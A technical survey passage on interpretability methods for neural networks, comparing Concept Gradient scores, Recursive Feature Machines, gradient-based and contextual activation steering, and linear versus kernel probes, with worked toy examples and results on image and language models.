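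In practice, the analyst can choose how many layers to train without estimating these quantities. The analyst first freezes every layer of the copy except the last, trains that layer on the concept and measures accuracy on held-out examples. The analyst then unfreezes one more layer at a time until accuracy stops improving.

Each step of this procedure gives c both an earlier representation and more layers to train, so accuracy could rise because the earlier representation contains more information or because c is more flexible. Bai and colleagues tested flexibility separately at two late cuts in a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They made c deeper by using up to four copies of a block of layers, but concept accuracy stayed at about 79%, so c's flexibility was not what limited accuracy at those cuts.

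Cutting too early causes a different problem. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and both indicate stripes. The output uses the first, l = h₁, but training happens to produce c = h₂. The gradients are then perpendicular, so CG is zero even though the output follows stripes perfectly. If training instead produces c = (h₁ + h₂)/2, which makes identical predictions on real images, CG is 1. Early layers contain more of this redundancy. When Bai and colleagues trained c with five random seeds, its gradient varied more between runs when fine-tuning began at an earlier layer.

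### Whether shared weights align the gradients

Starting c from the network's own weights is meant to make c use the same information as l. Bai and colleagues tested this at the pixel level, where c and l share an input even if their architectures differ. When c started from weights trained on general photographs instead of the bird classifier's weights, its accuracy fell from 97% to 92%, and the scores matched human annotations much worse. The match was also much worse when c had a different architecture.

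The paper attributes these results to a less accurate concept function and to mismatched use of the input. But the shared weights alone could also align the two gradients. In the extreme case, the upper layers reduce h to a single number r(h), the output is l = a·r(h), and the concept is c = w·r(h). If fine-tuning changes only w, both gradients are multiples of ∇r, and CG = a/w wherever ∇r is not zero. The share of positive scores for a class is then 0 or 1, even if the concept's labels are random. Real upper layers are wider and fine-tuning changes more of them, so the effect should be weaker, but neither version of the paper includes a control that would show by how much.

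A suitable control would train c on a made-up concept from the same starting weights. The labels could follow Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which gives each word type one random label, shared by every occurrence of the word. For birds, an analyst could invent an attribute, assign it at random to half the species and fine-tune c to predict it. Repeating this many times would show what scores arise without a real concept. If species with the made-up attribute got positive scores as consistently as species with real ones, the scores would not be evidence that the classifier uses the real attributes.

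The comparison is fair only if the real and made-up concepts get the same treatment. For ordinary probes, *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains the control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, and repeats the shuffling ten times across three versions of each model.

A second control would keep the real labels and the frozen lower layers but start the upper layers of c from random weights. This would remove the shared starting point without changing h. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses a similar idea, replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. The two versions of c should be about equally accurate. Otherwise, their scores could differ just because one learned the concept less well, which may explain the result with general photographs.

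One weakness of such tests is that their results depend on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. The paper therefore also used images containing several objects and trained one network to predict the shape and another to predict the digit, so that the correct explanation differed between them. A similar test of the Concept Gradient would compute scores for both concepts in both networks. Each network should get a high score only for the concept that determines its labels.

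### The sine experiment

*Concept Gradient* includes a test in which the true derivatives are known. The two inputs range from −1.65 to 1.65, and the concepts and output are approximately

c₁ = sin(0.54x₁), c₂ = sin(0.92x₂), y = 0.36c₁ + 0.23c₂.

The correct scores are therefore 0.36 and 0.23 for every input. Bai and colleagues trained one network to predict y and two more to predict the concepts. They compared the Concept Gradient with linear concept vectors from the first three hidden layers of the network that predicts y. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the Concept Gradient and 0.0347 for the best linear vectors. The square roots of these errors are 0.06 and 0.19, so the typical error of the best linear vectors was more than half the size of the correct scores.

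The difference probably comes more from scale than from direction. Both sine curves rise throughout this range, so each concept always increases along one input axis, and a linear vector along that axis gives the right sign everywhere. However, its sensitivity is per unit of the input, while the correct scores are per unit of the concept. Assuming evenly spread inputs and an exact gradient of y, even unit vectors pointing exactly along the two axes would have a mean squared error of about 0.025. Under the same assumptions, fitting a straight line to each sine and applying the Concept Gradient formula would reduce the error to about 0.005, close to the published 0.0036.

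The experiment thus supports dividing by the squared length, but gives little evidence about nonlinear concepts. Neither concept forms separate clusters or changes direction.

### The four points again

The four-point example, with output l = h₁h₂, does test this. If the analyst finds the concept function c = h₁h₂, the gradients of l and c are identical, so CG = 1 everywhere except at the origin, where both gradients are zero. This is the correct result, which no fixed direction can produce.

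The concept density ρ is another possible concept function. At (1, 1), with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, its gradient is (0.036, 0.036) and the gradient of the output is (1, 1), so

CG = 0.0719 / 0.00259 ≈ 27.8.

The table compares these two functions with the log ratio of the positive and negative densities.

| Point | c = h₁h₂ | c = ρ | c = log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
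| (1, 1) | 1 | 27.8 | 0.50 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | −5.0 | 0.75 |

The score of 27.8 is a correct derivative with respect to ρ. Near the centre of the cluster, the density has almost stopped rising while the output is still rising, so the ratio is very large. Dividing by a positive number cannot remove the sign reversal of ∇ρ·∇l beyond the centre, and here it makes the reversal much more abrupt. The score falls from about 350 at (1.03, 1.03) to about −130 at (1.04, 1.04).

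All three functions are positive at the same points, so they classify every input identically and have the same held-out accuracy, which Bai and colleagues use to choose the layer. Bai and colleagues note that the quality of an interpretation depends heavily on how accurately c captures the concept. For this method, c has to have the right slope as well as predict the right labels. An analyst can check the slope by comparing c with measured values of the concept, such as contrast or cell size, but can't check it with only yes-or-no labels.

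A neural network's concept function can have nearly flat areas too. Suppose that the network computes a logit z for stripes and converts it into a probability P. Since ∇P = P(1 − P)∇z, using the probability as the concept function gives

CG_P = CG_z / (P(1 − P)).

The factor 1/(P(1 − P)) is 4 when P = 0.5 and about 101 when P is 0.99 or 0.01. Ranking concepts by the size of this score would therefore favour those for which P is near 0 or 1. Using the logit avoids this distortion. But the logit's unit also depends on training, so a score of 2 for stripes and 1 for fur still does not establish that stripes matter twice as much.

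Bai and colleagues also tried averaging CG over eight slightly perturbed copies of each input, because gradients of deep networks can change abruptly, but this made little difference on birds. A more direct precaution would be to report ‖∇c‖ with each score and exclude inputs where it is close to zero.

### One concept at a time or all together

The general formula also handles several concepts at once if ∇c is a matrix with one column per concept. Its pseudo-inverse gives the effect of each concept with the others held fixed, whereas the one-concept formula lets the others change. Bai and colleagues show how far the two formulas' results can differ, using the output l = h₁ + h₂ and the overlapping concepts c₁ = h₁ and c₂ = h₁ + 0.1h₂.

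When the scores are computed separately, c₁ gets 1 and c₂ gets 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 (the paper mistakenly gives 1.01). When they are computed jointly, c₁ gets −9 and c₂ gets 10, because l = −9c₁ + 10c₂. Raising c₁ by one unit without changing c₂ requires increasing h₁ by 1 and decreasing h₂ by 10, which lowers the output by 9. Both sets of scores are correct derivatives, but only the joint scores hold the other concept fixed.

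The joint scores are very sensitive to small differences between concepts. If c₂ were h₁ + 0.01h₂, the joint scores would be −99 and 100, and a small error in either concept function would change them greatly. Bai and colleagues recommend separate scores, which agreed much better with human annotations of birds. This agreement is unsurprising, because people who label a bird's attributes do not imagine changing one while holding the related ones fixed.

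When concepts are scored separately, one can still get a high score even if the output can be computed without it. For example, if the concepts stay the same but the output is l = h₁, which is exactly c₁, the separate scores are 1 and 0.99, so the concepts seem almost equally important. The joint scores are 1 and 0. Similarly, in Nicolson and colleagues' networks, "red" got a high score because it overlapped with "triangle". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses the linear version of the problem by turning correlated concept vectors into isolated ones.

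Joint scores also require the analyst to list the relevant concepts. If c₁ were missing from the list, c₂ would again score 0.99, and the result would not show the omission. When concepts overlap, the analyst can compute both separate and joint scores. If a concept scores high separately but close to zero jointly, its apparent influence may come from another concept on the list.

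## The view that nonlinear learners should be used to find a few directions

The Concept Gradient keeps its nonlinear concept function c(h) and differentiates it at every input. Other methods train a nonlinear function only to find a few important directions, then discard the function. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) did this for large language models in *Aggregate and conquer*, to get vectors for detecting concepts in text and for steering. Measuring how the output depends on the concept takes a further step, which neither use requires.

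### How a Recursive Feature Machine finds directions

They use the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), an algorithm that Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a representation for each. The analyst collects prompts with labels y, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and takes h from the last token of each prompt. The algorithm then runs separately in each layer:

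1. Fit a concept function by kernel ridge regression, c(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ κ_M(h, hᵢ), with weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of examples, and λ limits the size of the weights.
2. Differentiate c at every example and average the outer products of the gradients: M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇c(hᵢ) ∇c(hᵢ)ᵀ. This matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
3. Put the new M into the kernel and return to step 1. Beaglehole and colleagues run eight rounds.
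4. Take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues as concept vectors.

The kernel is

κ_M(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / b),

where b is the bandwidth. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖/b).

For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average of (∇c(hᵢ)·v)², the squared slope of c along v. The top eigenvector of M is the direction with the largest average squared slope, and the second eigenvector is the direction with the largest average squared slope among those perpendicular to the first.

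Putting M into the kernel stretches the directions that matter to c and shrinks the others. If two examples differ only along a direction with eigenvalue zero, the new kernel treats them as identical. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed the benefit on 553 photographs of planes and trucks, each with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The first round fitted the training photographs perfectly but classified only 55.8% of new ones correctly. After several rounds, accuracy on new photographs was 100%, and M was concentrated on the star's pixels.

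The method suits concepts that depend on only a few directions, even if the dependence is nonlinear. Beaglehole and colleagues used one to six eigenvectors per layer for detection, depending on the dataset, and only the top one for steering.

### What averaging loses

The concept density ρ is also a kernel predictor, but it gives every example the same weight, whereas ridge regression chooses weights that fit the labels. The density gradient gives a separate vector at each input, while the AGOP averages over all the examples, so its eigenvectors don't depend on the input.

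Averaging also loses the sign, because ∇c and −∇c have the same outer product. For example, if c(h) = w·h, then M = wwᵀ, and both w and −w are eigenvectors. Beaglehole and colleagues restore the sign by flipping v if h·v correlates negatively with the labels.

Outer products discard the gradient's sign, which can be an advantage. When a concept is a linear direction, the density gradient reverses beyond the centre of a cluster, but this doesn't affect the outer products, and the labels then give the vector its correct sign. However, correlated noise can presumably tilt an RFM vector as it tilts a linear probe, because c, like the probe, predicts the concept from the representation.

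### A plane for the four points

In the four-point example, label the striped corners 1 and the plain corners −1 for now. By symmetry, ridge regression gives all four examples weights of equal size, so c is a multiple of the concept density. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at each example. If the slope at the peak counts as zero, the gradients of c are, for some q > 0,

- (q, q) at (1, 1) and (−q, −q) at (−1, −1);
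- (−q, q) at (1, −1) and (q, −q) at (−1, 1).

These add up to zero, so an average gradient would be as useless here as the mean difference. The outer products do not cancel:

M = (q²/2) [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + (q²/2) [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = q² [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

The two eigenvalues are equal, so the AGOP gives a plane rather than a direction. Further rounds change only the effective bandwidth. With only two coordinates, the plane is the whole space, so finding it isn't informative. But if the same four points lay in a layer with 2,048 coordinates and differed only in the first two, M would have two equal positive eigenvalues and 2,046 zeros. The analyst would then know which plane contains the concept, which neither the mean difference nor a linear probe can show here.

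Keeping only the top eigenvector would lose this result. When the eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, so sampling noise determines which one the software returns. All of them have zero correlation with the labels, so the rule for choosing the sign also fails. A TCAV score computed with such a vector is again 0.5 for the striped class.

The choice of labels can also favour one direction arbitrarily. Beaglehole and colleagues use labels of 1 and 0 and leave out the constant term. With b = 5 and no ridge penalty, the eigenvalue for (1, −1), the line through the plain corners, is then 3.6 times that for (1, 1) after the first round. If the analyst treated "plain" as the concept instead, the line through the striped corners would have the larger eigenvalue. Keeping both eigenvectors avoids the problem.

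### Steering with one vector

Beaglehole and colleagues asked two language models to rewrite Python programs and steered them towards JavaScript by adding a vector in every layer. They used GPT-4o to rate the results. RFM vectors did best overall, ahead of those from linear regression, logistic regression and the mean difference. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation, produced no valid translation. When they steered towards Mandarin, German or Spanish instead, all five methods did about equally well.

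RFMs also accept graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained one on product reviews rated from one to five. They could then make a model write mildly positive or negative reviews, as well as extreme ones, by varying the strength of the resulting vector.

Steering can work even when the concept is not a direction. In the four-point example, where the output is l(h) = h₁h₂, adding (2, 2) to every corner makes all four outputs positive. The striped corners give 9 and 1, and each plain corner gives 3. Adding (−2, −2) also makes all four outputs positive. The two vectors point in opposite directions and both produce the concept, so successful steering doesn't show that either vector represents it.

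### Following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, make the opposite choice and keep the local gradient. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small neural network to classify representations by attribute, such as the tone of a reply. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and one output logit per attribute. To steer, they define a loss 𝓛 as the average logit of the attributes to avoid minus the average logit of those to produce, and move the representation by

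h′ = h − η ∇𝓛(h).

The gradient depends on h, so different inputs move in different directions. Each input can move in one step or several, with a step size η that shrinks after each step.

The four points show why this can help. Suppose the classifier's logit for "striped" is h₁h₂, whose gradient is (h₂, h₁). With η fixed at 0.5, a plain animal at (1, −0.8) enters the region around (1, 1) after three steps, while one at (0.8, −1) enters the region around (−1, −1), so each goes to the nearer striped cluster. An animal at exactly (1, −1) moves towards the origin, where the gradient vanishes, and never becomes striped.

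A concept may also need different directions in different regions of a language model's representation space. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), steering vectors computed for separate clusters of representations differed substantially from the single mean-difference vector.

To test K-Steering, Oozeer and colleagues built ToneBank, a set of questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as casual, cautious or expert. They compared it with adding mean-difference vectors, averaged when there were several target tones. A separate classifier on the final layer measured how much each method raised the probability of the target tones:

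| Target tones | Method | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| One | Mean difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Two | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Two | Mean difference | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Three | Mean difference | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

K-Steering scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, but the scoring classifier has the same design as the one that supplies the gradients, which may favour K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the text. For each row and model, they chose the combination of tones on which the classifier's scores for the methods differed most. The judge gave the same ranking as the classifier in six of the nine cases and rated the mean difference higher in the other three.

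The advantage was also smaller in other settings. When they steered every layer at once on six pairs of debating styles, neither method was clearly better. They removed a tone by reflecting h across the plane perpendicular to the local gradient. Removing the mean-difference direction worked better than this reflection for five of the six tones and equally well for the other.

Local gradients also take more computation, because the software has to recompute them for each token the model writes. *WAQS* (2026) reduces this computation by using a quadratic probe. The gradient of a quadratic function, such as h₁h₂, is a linear function of h plus a constant, so the analyst can build the whole intervention into the model's weights.

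### Varying the strength along a fixed direction

A compromise is to fix the direction and let only the strength depend on the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use

h′ = h + (s·h + s₀) d,

where d is a concept vector, usually from an RFM. They learn s and s₀ in each layer from about ten example replies per task, by training the steered model to predict the next token.

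This recovers some of what the AGOP loses, because the strength can be positive for one input and negative for another. In the four-point example, if d = (1, 0) and the strength is h₂ − h₁, the plain corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) move to (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the striped corners stay where they are. Any other direction would also work with a suitable strength, except the diagonal through the plain corners, because h₁h₂ is never positive along it.

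Real models show a similar tolerance. Hsu and colleagues steered four models on 11 tasks, such as step-by-step reasoning and translation. On Qwen2.5-7B, RFM vectors had an average success rate of 65% at a fixed strength and 87% at a learned strength. Random directions with a learned strength reached 72%, higher than RFM vectors with a fixed one, and came close to RFM vectors with a learned strength on six tasks.

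The choice of estimator mattered less than the strength. At a fixed strength, mean-difference or logistic-regression vectors scored slightly higher than RFM vectors on each of the four models. With learned strengths, RFM vectors came first on three models and tied for first on the fourth.

### Sensitivity to the training data

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, show how much RFM vectors depend on details of the training data. They used 512 concepts, such as fears, moods and areas of expertise. The positive prompts begin with an instruction that invokes the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The negative prompts omit this instruction. All prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, and the analyst has to choose which one to take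 h from.

With Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from one of these tokens successfully steered the model towards about 75% of the fears, and vectors from another towards only about 10%. For moods, the success rates were 73% with the first token and 99% with the second. Davarmanesh and colleagues automatically choose, for each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction. They identify it using attention weights, which control how much a model draws on one token when it computes the representation of another. This raised the average success rate to 78%, from 49% with the token that Beaglehole and colleagues used.

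They then replaced the label 1 with the token's attention to the instruction, because an instruction about fear should affect a question about fear more than a question about the colour of the sky. Success rose above 90%. Better tokens also helped the mean difference and other linear methods, so the problem is not specific to RFMs. An analyst who finds that a concept vector has no influence should therefore try other tokens before concluding that the output does not depend on the concept.

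Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question in *RAPTOR* whether such elaborate estimators are worthwhile. RAPTOR is a logistic-regression probe with a penalty on large weights. Its only setting is the size of the penalty, which the analyst tunes on held-out data. In tests on six language models and six datasets, it detected concepts about as accurately as xRFM, an estimator based on RFMs, and trained much faster.

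Its vectors were also more stable. Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the examples, recomputed the vector, repeated this 20 times and measured the average absolute cosine between the results. RAPTOR scored consistently higher than xRFM, although the mean difference was more stable still. Their theory explains how the penalty affects stability. If a probe's vector has a part of length A along the true direction and random noise of length B perpendicular to it, two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine of about

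A² / (A² + B²).

With A = B this is 0.5, and with A = 3B it is 0.9. The penalty changes the ratio of A to B.

This is a good argument for linear probes when one direction represents the concept. But for the four points, RAPTOR's penalty would give a weight vector of exactly zero. The stability test also compares individual vectors. The top eigenvector of an AGOP can be unstable because the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, while the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors may still be stable. Comparing the planes would be a fairer test for concepts that no single direction represents.

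Accuracy and stability do not guarantee good steering either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicts a vector's steering effect largely from its cosine with the mean difference.

### Turning the vectors into an output sensitivity

RFMs, K-Steering's classifier and RAPTOR learn only from representations and concept labels, so their vectors, like a probe's accuracy, do not depend on the output map l. To measure how the output depends on the concept, the analyst has to use the gradient of l.

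The simplest way is to treat the top eigenvector v as a concept activation vector and compute S = ∇l(h)·v. This is reasonable if the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second. If it isn't, the analyst can put the top m eigenvectors into a matrix V as columns and compute

‖Vᵀ∇l(h)‖² / ‖∇l(h)‖²,

the share of the output's squared gradient that lies in the concept's subspace. For a randomly oriented gradient in d dimensions, the expected share is m/d, which gives a baseline. But a high share does not establish that the output follows the concept. In the plane of the four points, the share is 1 for l = h₁h₂ and also for l = h₁, which has the same average for striped and plain animals.

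The analyst can also compute an AGOP for the output itself, M_l = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇l(hᵢ) ∇l(hᵢ)ᵀ. Then vᵀM_l v is the average squared sensitivity to v, so positive and negative sensitivities don't cancel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed such a matrix with respect to pixels for a network that detects lipstick in photographs of faces, and it highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27%. The matrix correctly identified what the network used, but it doesn't show whether the eyes counted for or against lipstick.

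To keep the sign, the analyst has to keep c as well as its directions. Step 2 of the RFM already computes ∇c(hᵢ), so S = ∇l(hᵢ)·∇c(hᵢ) takes little extra work. At all four corners, S is 2q if l = h₁h₂ and −2q if l = −h₁h₂. If l = h₁, S is q at two corners and −q at the other two, which average to zero. These are the right answers, but using the local gradient also brings back the sign reversal. With one example per corner, the Laplace kernel's sharp peak makes c fall as soon as a point moves outwards past its corner.

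The AGOP could still help the local methods by reducing the number of dimensions. An analyst could find the plane with the AGOP, project the concept examples onto that plane, and compute the log ratio of the positive and negative densities there. The gradient of that ratio keeps its sign beyond the corners, and estimating it takes far fewer examples in two dimensions than in 2,048. None of these papers tests this combination.

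## Whether concepts in trained networks are nonlinear

A kernel probe may classify new examples more accurately than a linear one for either of two reasons. The network may have spread "striped" over several clusters, as in the four-point example, in an arrangement that only the kernel probe detects. Or the kernel probe may itself compute the concept, from information about the photograph that the network has kept but never combined to represent stripes.

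Both explanations predict a gap in accuracy, so finding a gap isn't enough to tell which is correct. Finding no gap is more informative, because there is little reason to use a kernel if a linear probe detects the concept just as well.

### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two kinds of probe on three networks. A small network recognised handwritten digits, another sorted heartbeats into normal and abnormal, and Inception-v3, a large image classifier, identified 200 species of bird. The concepts were four features of digits (such as loops), four types of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 visual attributes of birds. For each concept and layer, they trained a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a linear probe on 200 positives and 200 negatives, then tested both on 100 held-out examples.

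The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate on all three datasets, with the largest gap in the last layers. Its accuracy also tended to rise with depth, averaging 93% in the last hidden layer of the bird network. In two earlier layers of that network, the classifiers generalised poorly, and some did no better than chance in a permutation test.

Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the growing lead to the shrinking number of coordinates. They cite a theorem by Cover, which implies that a hyperplane can produce

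2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ C(n−1, k)

different labellings of n points in general position in d dimensions, where C(n−1, k) is a binomial coefficient. The last hidden layer of their digit network has only 5 units. If training has drawn all images of each digit close to a single point, there are ten points in five dimensions, and a hyperplane can produce 764 of the 1,024 possible labellings. A linear probe would then fail on about a quarter of all concepts that depend on the digit, whatever they mean. In the layer before, which has 10 units, it could represent all of them. The poor linear accuracy may therefore result from an unusually narrow layer.

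The high kernel accuracy on digits is also weak evidence that the network represents loops. A kernel classifier that can tell the digits apart only has to learn which five have a loop, and it should do about as well with five digits chosen at random. The permutation test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffles the labels of individual images, so images of the same digit get different labels. Two of the four concepts are also the same test, because 1, 4 and 7 are the digits with a vertical line and the other seven are the ones that count as curved.

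For birds, the last hidden layer has 2,048 coordinates and the training set has 400 examples, so a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the training set. The number of coordinates therefore can't explain the gap between the linear probe and the kernel classifier. If the linear probe does worse on new photographs, it has overfitted or trained badly. Part of the gap may also come from the training methods, since the linear probe used stochastic gradient descent and the kernel classifier used a standard support vector solver.

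A second bird classifier, ResNet-50, showed a much smaller gap. In its last hidden layer, the kernel classifier averaged 89% and the linear probe 87%, each with a margin of one point. A linear probe could score at most about 75% on a concept arranged like the four points, because a line can classify at most three of them correctly. Since the probe averaged 87%, at most about half of the attributes could be arranged that way, even if it scored 100% on all the others.

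### Prostate cancer grades

A linear boundary was enough in Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical case study. They trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them died of it. The inputs included age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks. Doctors combine the Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which the network did not receive. A support vector classifier with a linear kernel, trained on 250 positives and 250 negatives for each grade, detected the grades in the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy on held-out patients.

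The results also agreed with medical knowledge. Patients whose representations fell in the regions for higher grades were more likely to die, and the Gleason scores were the most important inputs for recognising a grade. But each grade follows from the two scores by a short rule. For example, 3 and 4 give grade 2, while 4 and 3 give grade 3. A probe might also work out the grade from an untrained network that passed both scores along, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the network learned the grading system in training.

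A concept with several values can also be curved even when a classifier with a linear kernel detects each value. If the five grades lay in order on a straight line, a hyperplane could separate grade 1 or grade 5 from the other grades, but not grade 3. With negatives drawn equally from the other four grades, a linear classifier for grade 3 would then be correct on at most 75% of a balanced test set. An accuracy of 90% or more for every grade therefore suggests a bent arrangement in which a hyperplane can separate each grade from the rest.

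### Hallucinations in a language model

Beaglehole and colleagues compared probes on representations from Llama-3.1-8B. Their kernel probe, the Recursive Feature Machine, learns which directions matter as it fits the labels. The task was to detect hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. For HaluEval-Wild, the task was instead to assign questions likely to cause hallucinations to one of six categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the best single layer and then for all layers combined.

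| Test | Kernel | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions, one layer | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| HaluEval general, one layer | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| FAVA, one layer | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild, one layer | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| HaluEval questions, all layers | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| HaluEval general, all layers | 83.7 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

On HaluEval's question-answering task, the kernel probe was slightly worse than both linear probes when using a single layer and slightly better when using all layers combined. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the margins of error were three to six points, larger than most of the differences between the probes.

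The one large gap, 82.0% for the kernel probe against 71.0% for logistic regression, comes from a transfer test in which Beaglehole and colleagues used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in general text. Logistic regression missed most of the hallucinations. A detector that flagged almost nothing still scored 67.3%, so 71.0% is close to the score for detecting nothing. Linear regression reached 78.6%, and LAT, an older linear method, reached 80.1%. The kernel probe therefore beat the best linear method by only about two points, and most of the 11-point gap reflects the choice of linear method.

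In a single layer of the same model, the kernel probe was better than linear regression at detecting harmful requests, worse at detecting toxic chat, and about as good at detecting untruthful answers. Beaglehole and colleagues take their results as further support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions or low-dimensional subspaces, but they say there are exceptions.

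### Circles and helices

The clearest exceptions are concepts with more than two values. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not break down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are active together and each limits the values the other can take.

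Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and examined the part of the representation that each group accounted for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers concluded that these models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

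The usual reply is that such circles are still built from linear parts, and Engels and colleagues agree. They call the features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, projecting each day onto Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday and at most cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62 for the others, so a linear probe can detect Monday perfectly. It can also detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. It can't detect a set such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because no line separates those days from the rest.

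No single direction represents the concept "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero, so their average is the zero vector. Measuring how an output depends on this concept requires a direction that changes with h, even though all of these directions lie in one plane.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the model uses the whole circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the representation of a weekday in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle and measured the response in later layers. When they did this in an early layer, the response changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. Small steps in any direction also had the least effect near the days. A gradient at a real weekday would therefore understate the effect of a full step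 to the next day.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose representations fall in the gaps between days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. In web text, the days formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift each context gave to all seven days.

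These results favour discrete clusters over a continuous curve, at least for a concept whose values are discrete. A kernel classifier assumes clusters, but a linear probe can also detect each of these seven. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a circle may be present without being used in the calculation.

Representations of character counts can also form a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this geometry in a language model deciding where to break a line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measures how well an idealised helix fits representations of such counts. The helix explained 69% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation for counts from 20 to 150 characters, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

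The same study trained models to match different shapes. The average line-break error was 7.3 characters for a model trained to match the helix and 8.4 for one trained to place the counts evenly along a straight line. Training directly on line breaking reduced the error to 4.6, although the resulting representations matched the helix less closely than the first model's did. The curve seems to help more than a line, but it doesn't capture everything the task requires.

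### What a flexible map can find

All of this evidence is open to the objection that a nonlinear probe can compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang addressed this objection in 2019 with control tasks. Other researchers proposed penalising complex probes or reporting a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, but they never agreed on how flexible a probe should be.

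Interventions have the same problem as probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst rewrites the representation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The analyst then copies those coordinates from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The analyst usually restricts the change of coordinates to a rotation, and so assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace.

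Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs and that, for each output, some setting of the layer produces it. An arbitrary invertible map can then identify the input and arrange the coordinates so that each swap gives the required answer. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data.

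In practice, researchers could often learn a nonlinear map that matched a network to a proposed algorithm. They used sentences in which two people appear and one gives the other something, so the model has to name the recipient. For Pythia language models with random weights, a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly, although these models had learned nothing. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every step, including the first. A linear map's results followed the model's own performance much more closely.

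In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, none of the maps did better than chance for one of the three algorithms tested, probably because the nonlinear map was still too small. The nonlinear map for the language model also did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which linear maps may miss nonlinear structure, but allowing any map finds structure everywhere.

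### Controls

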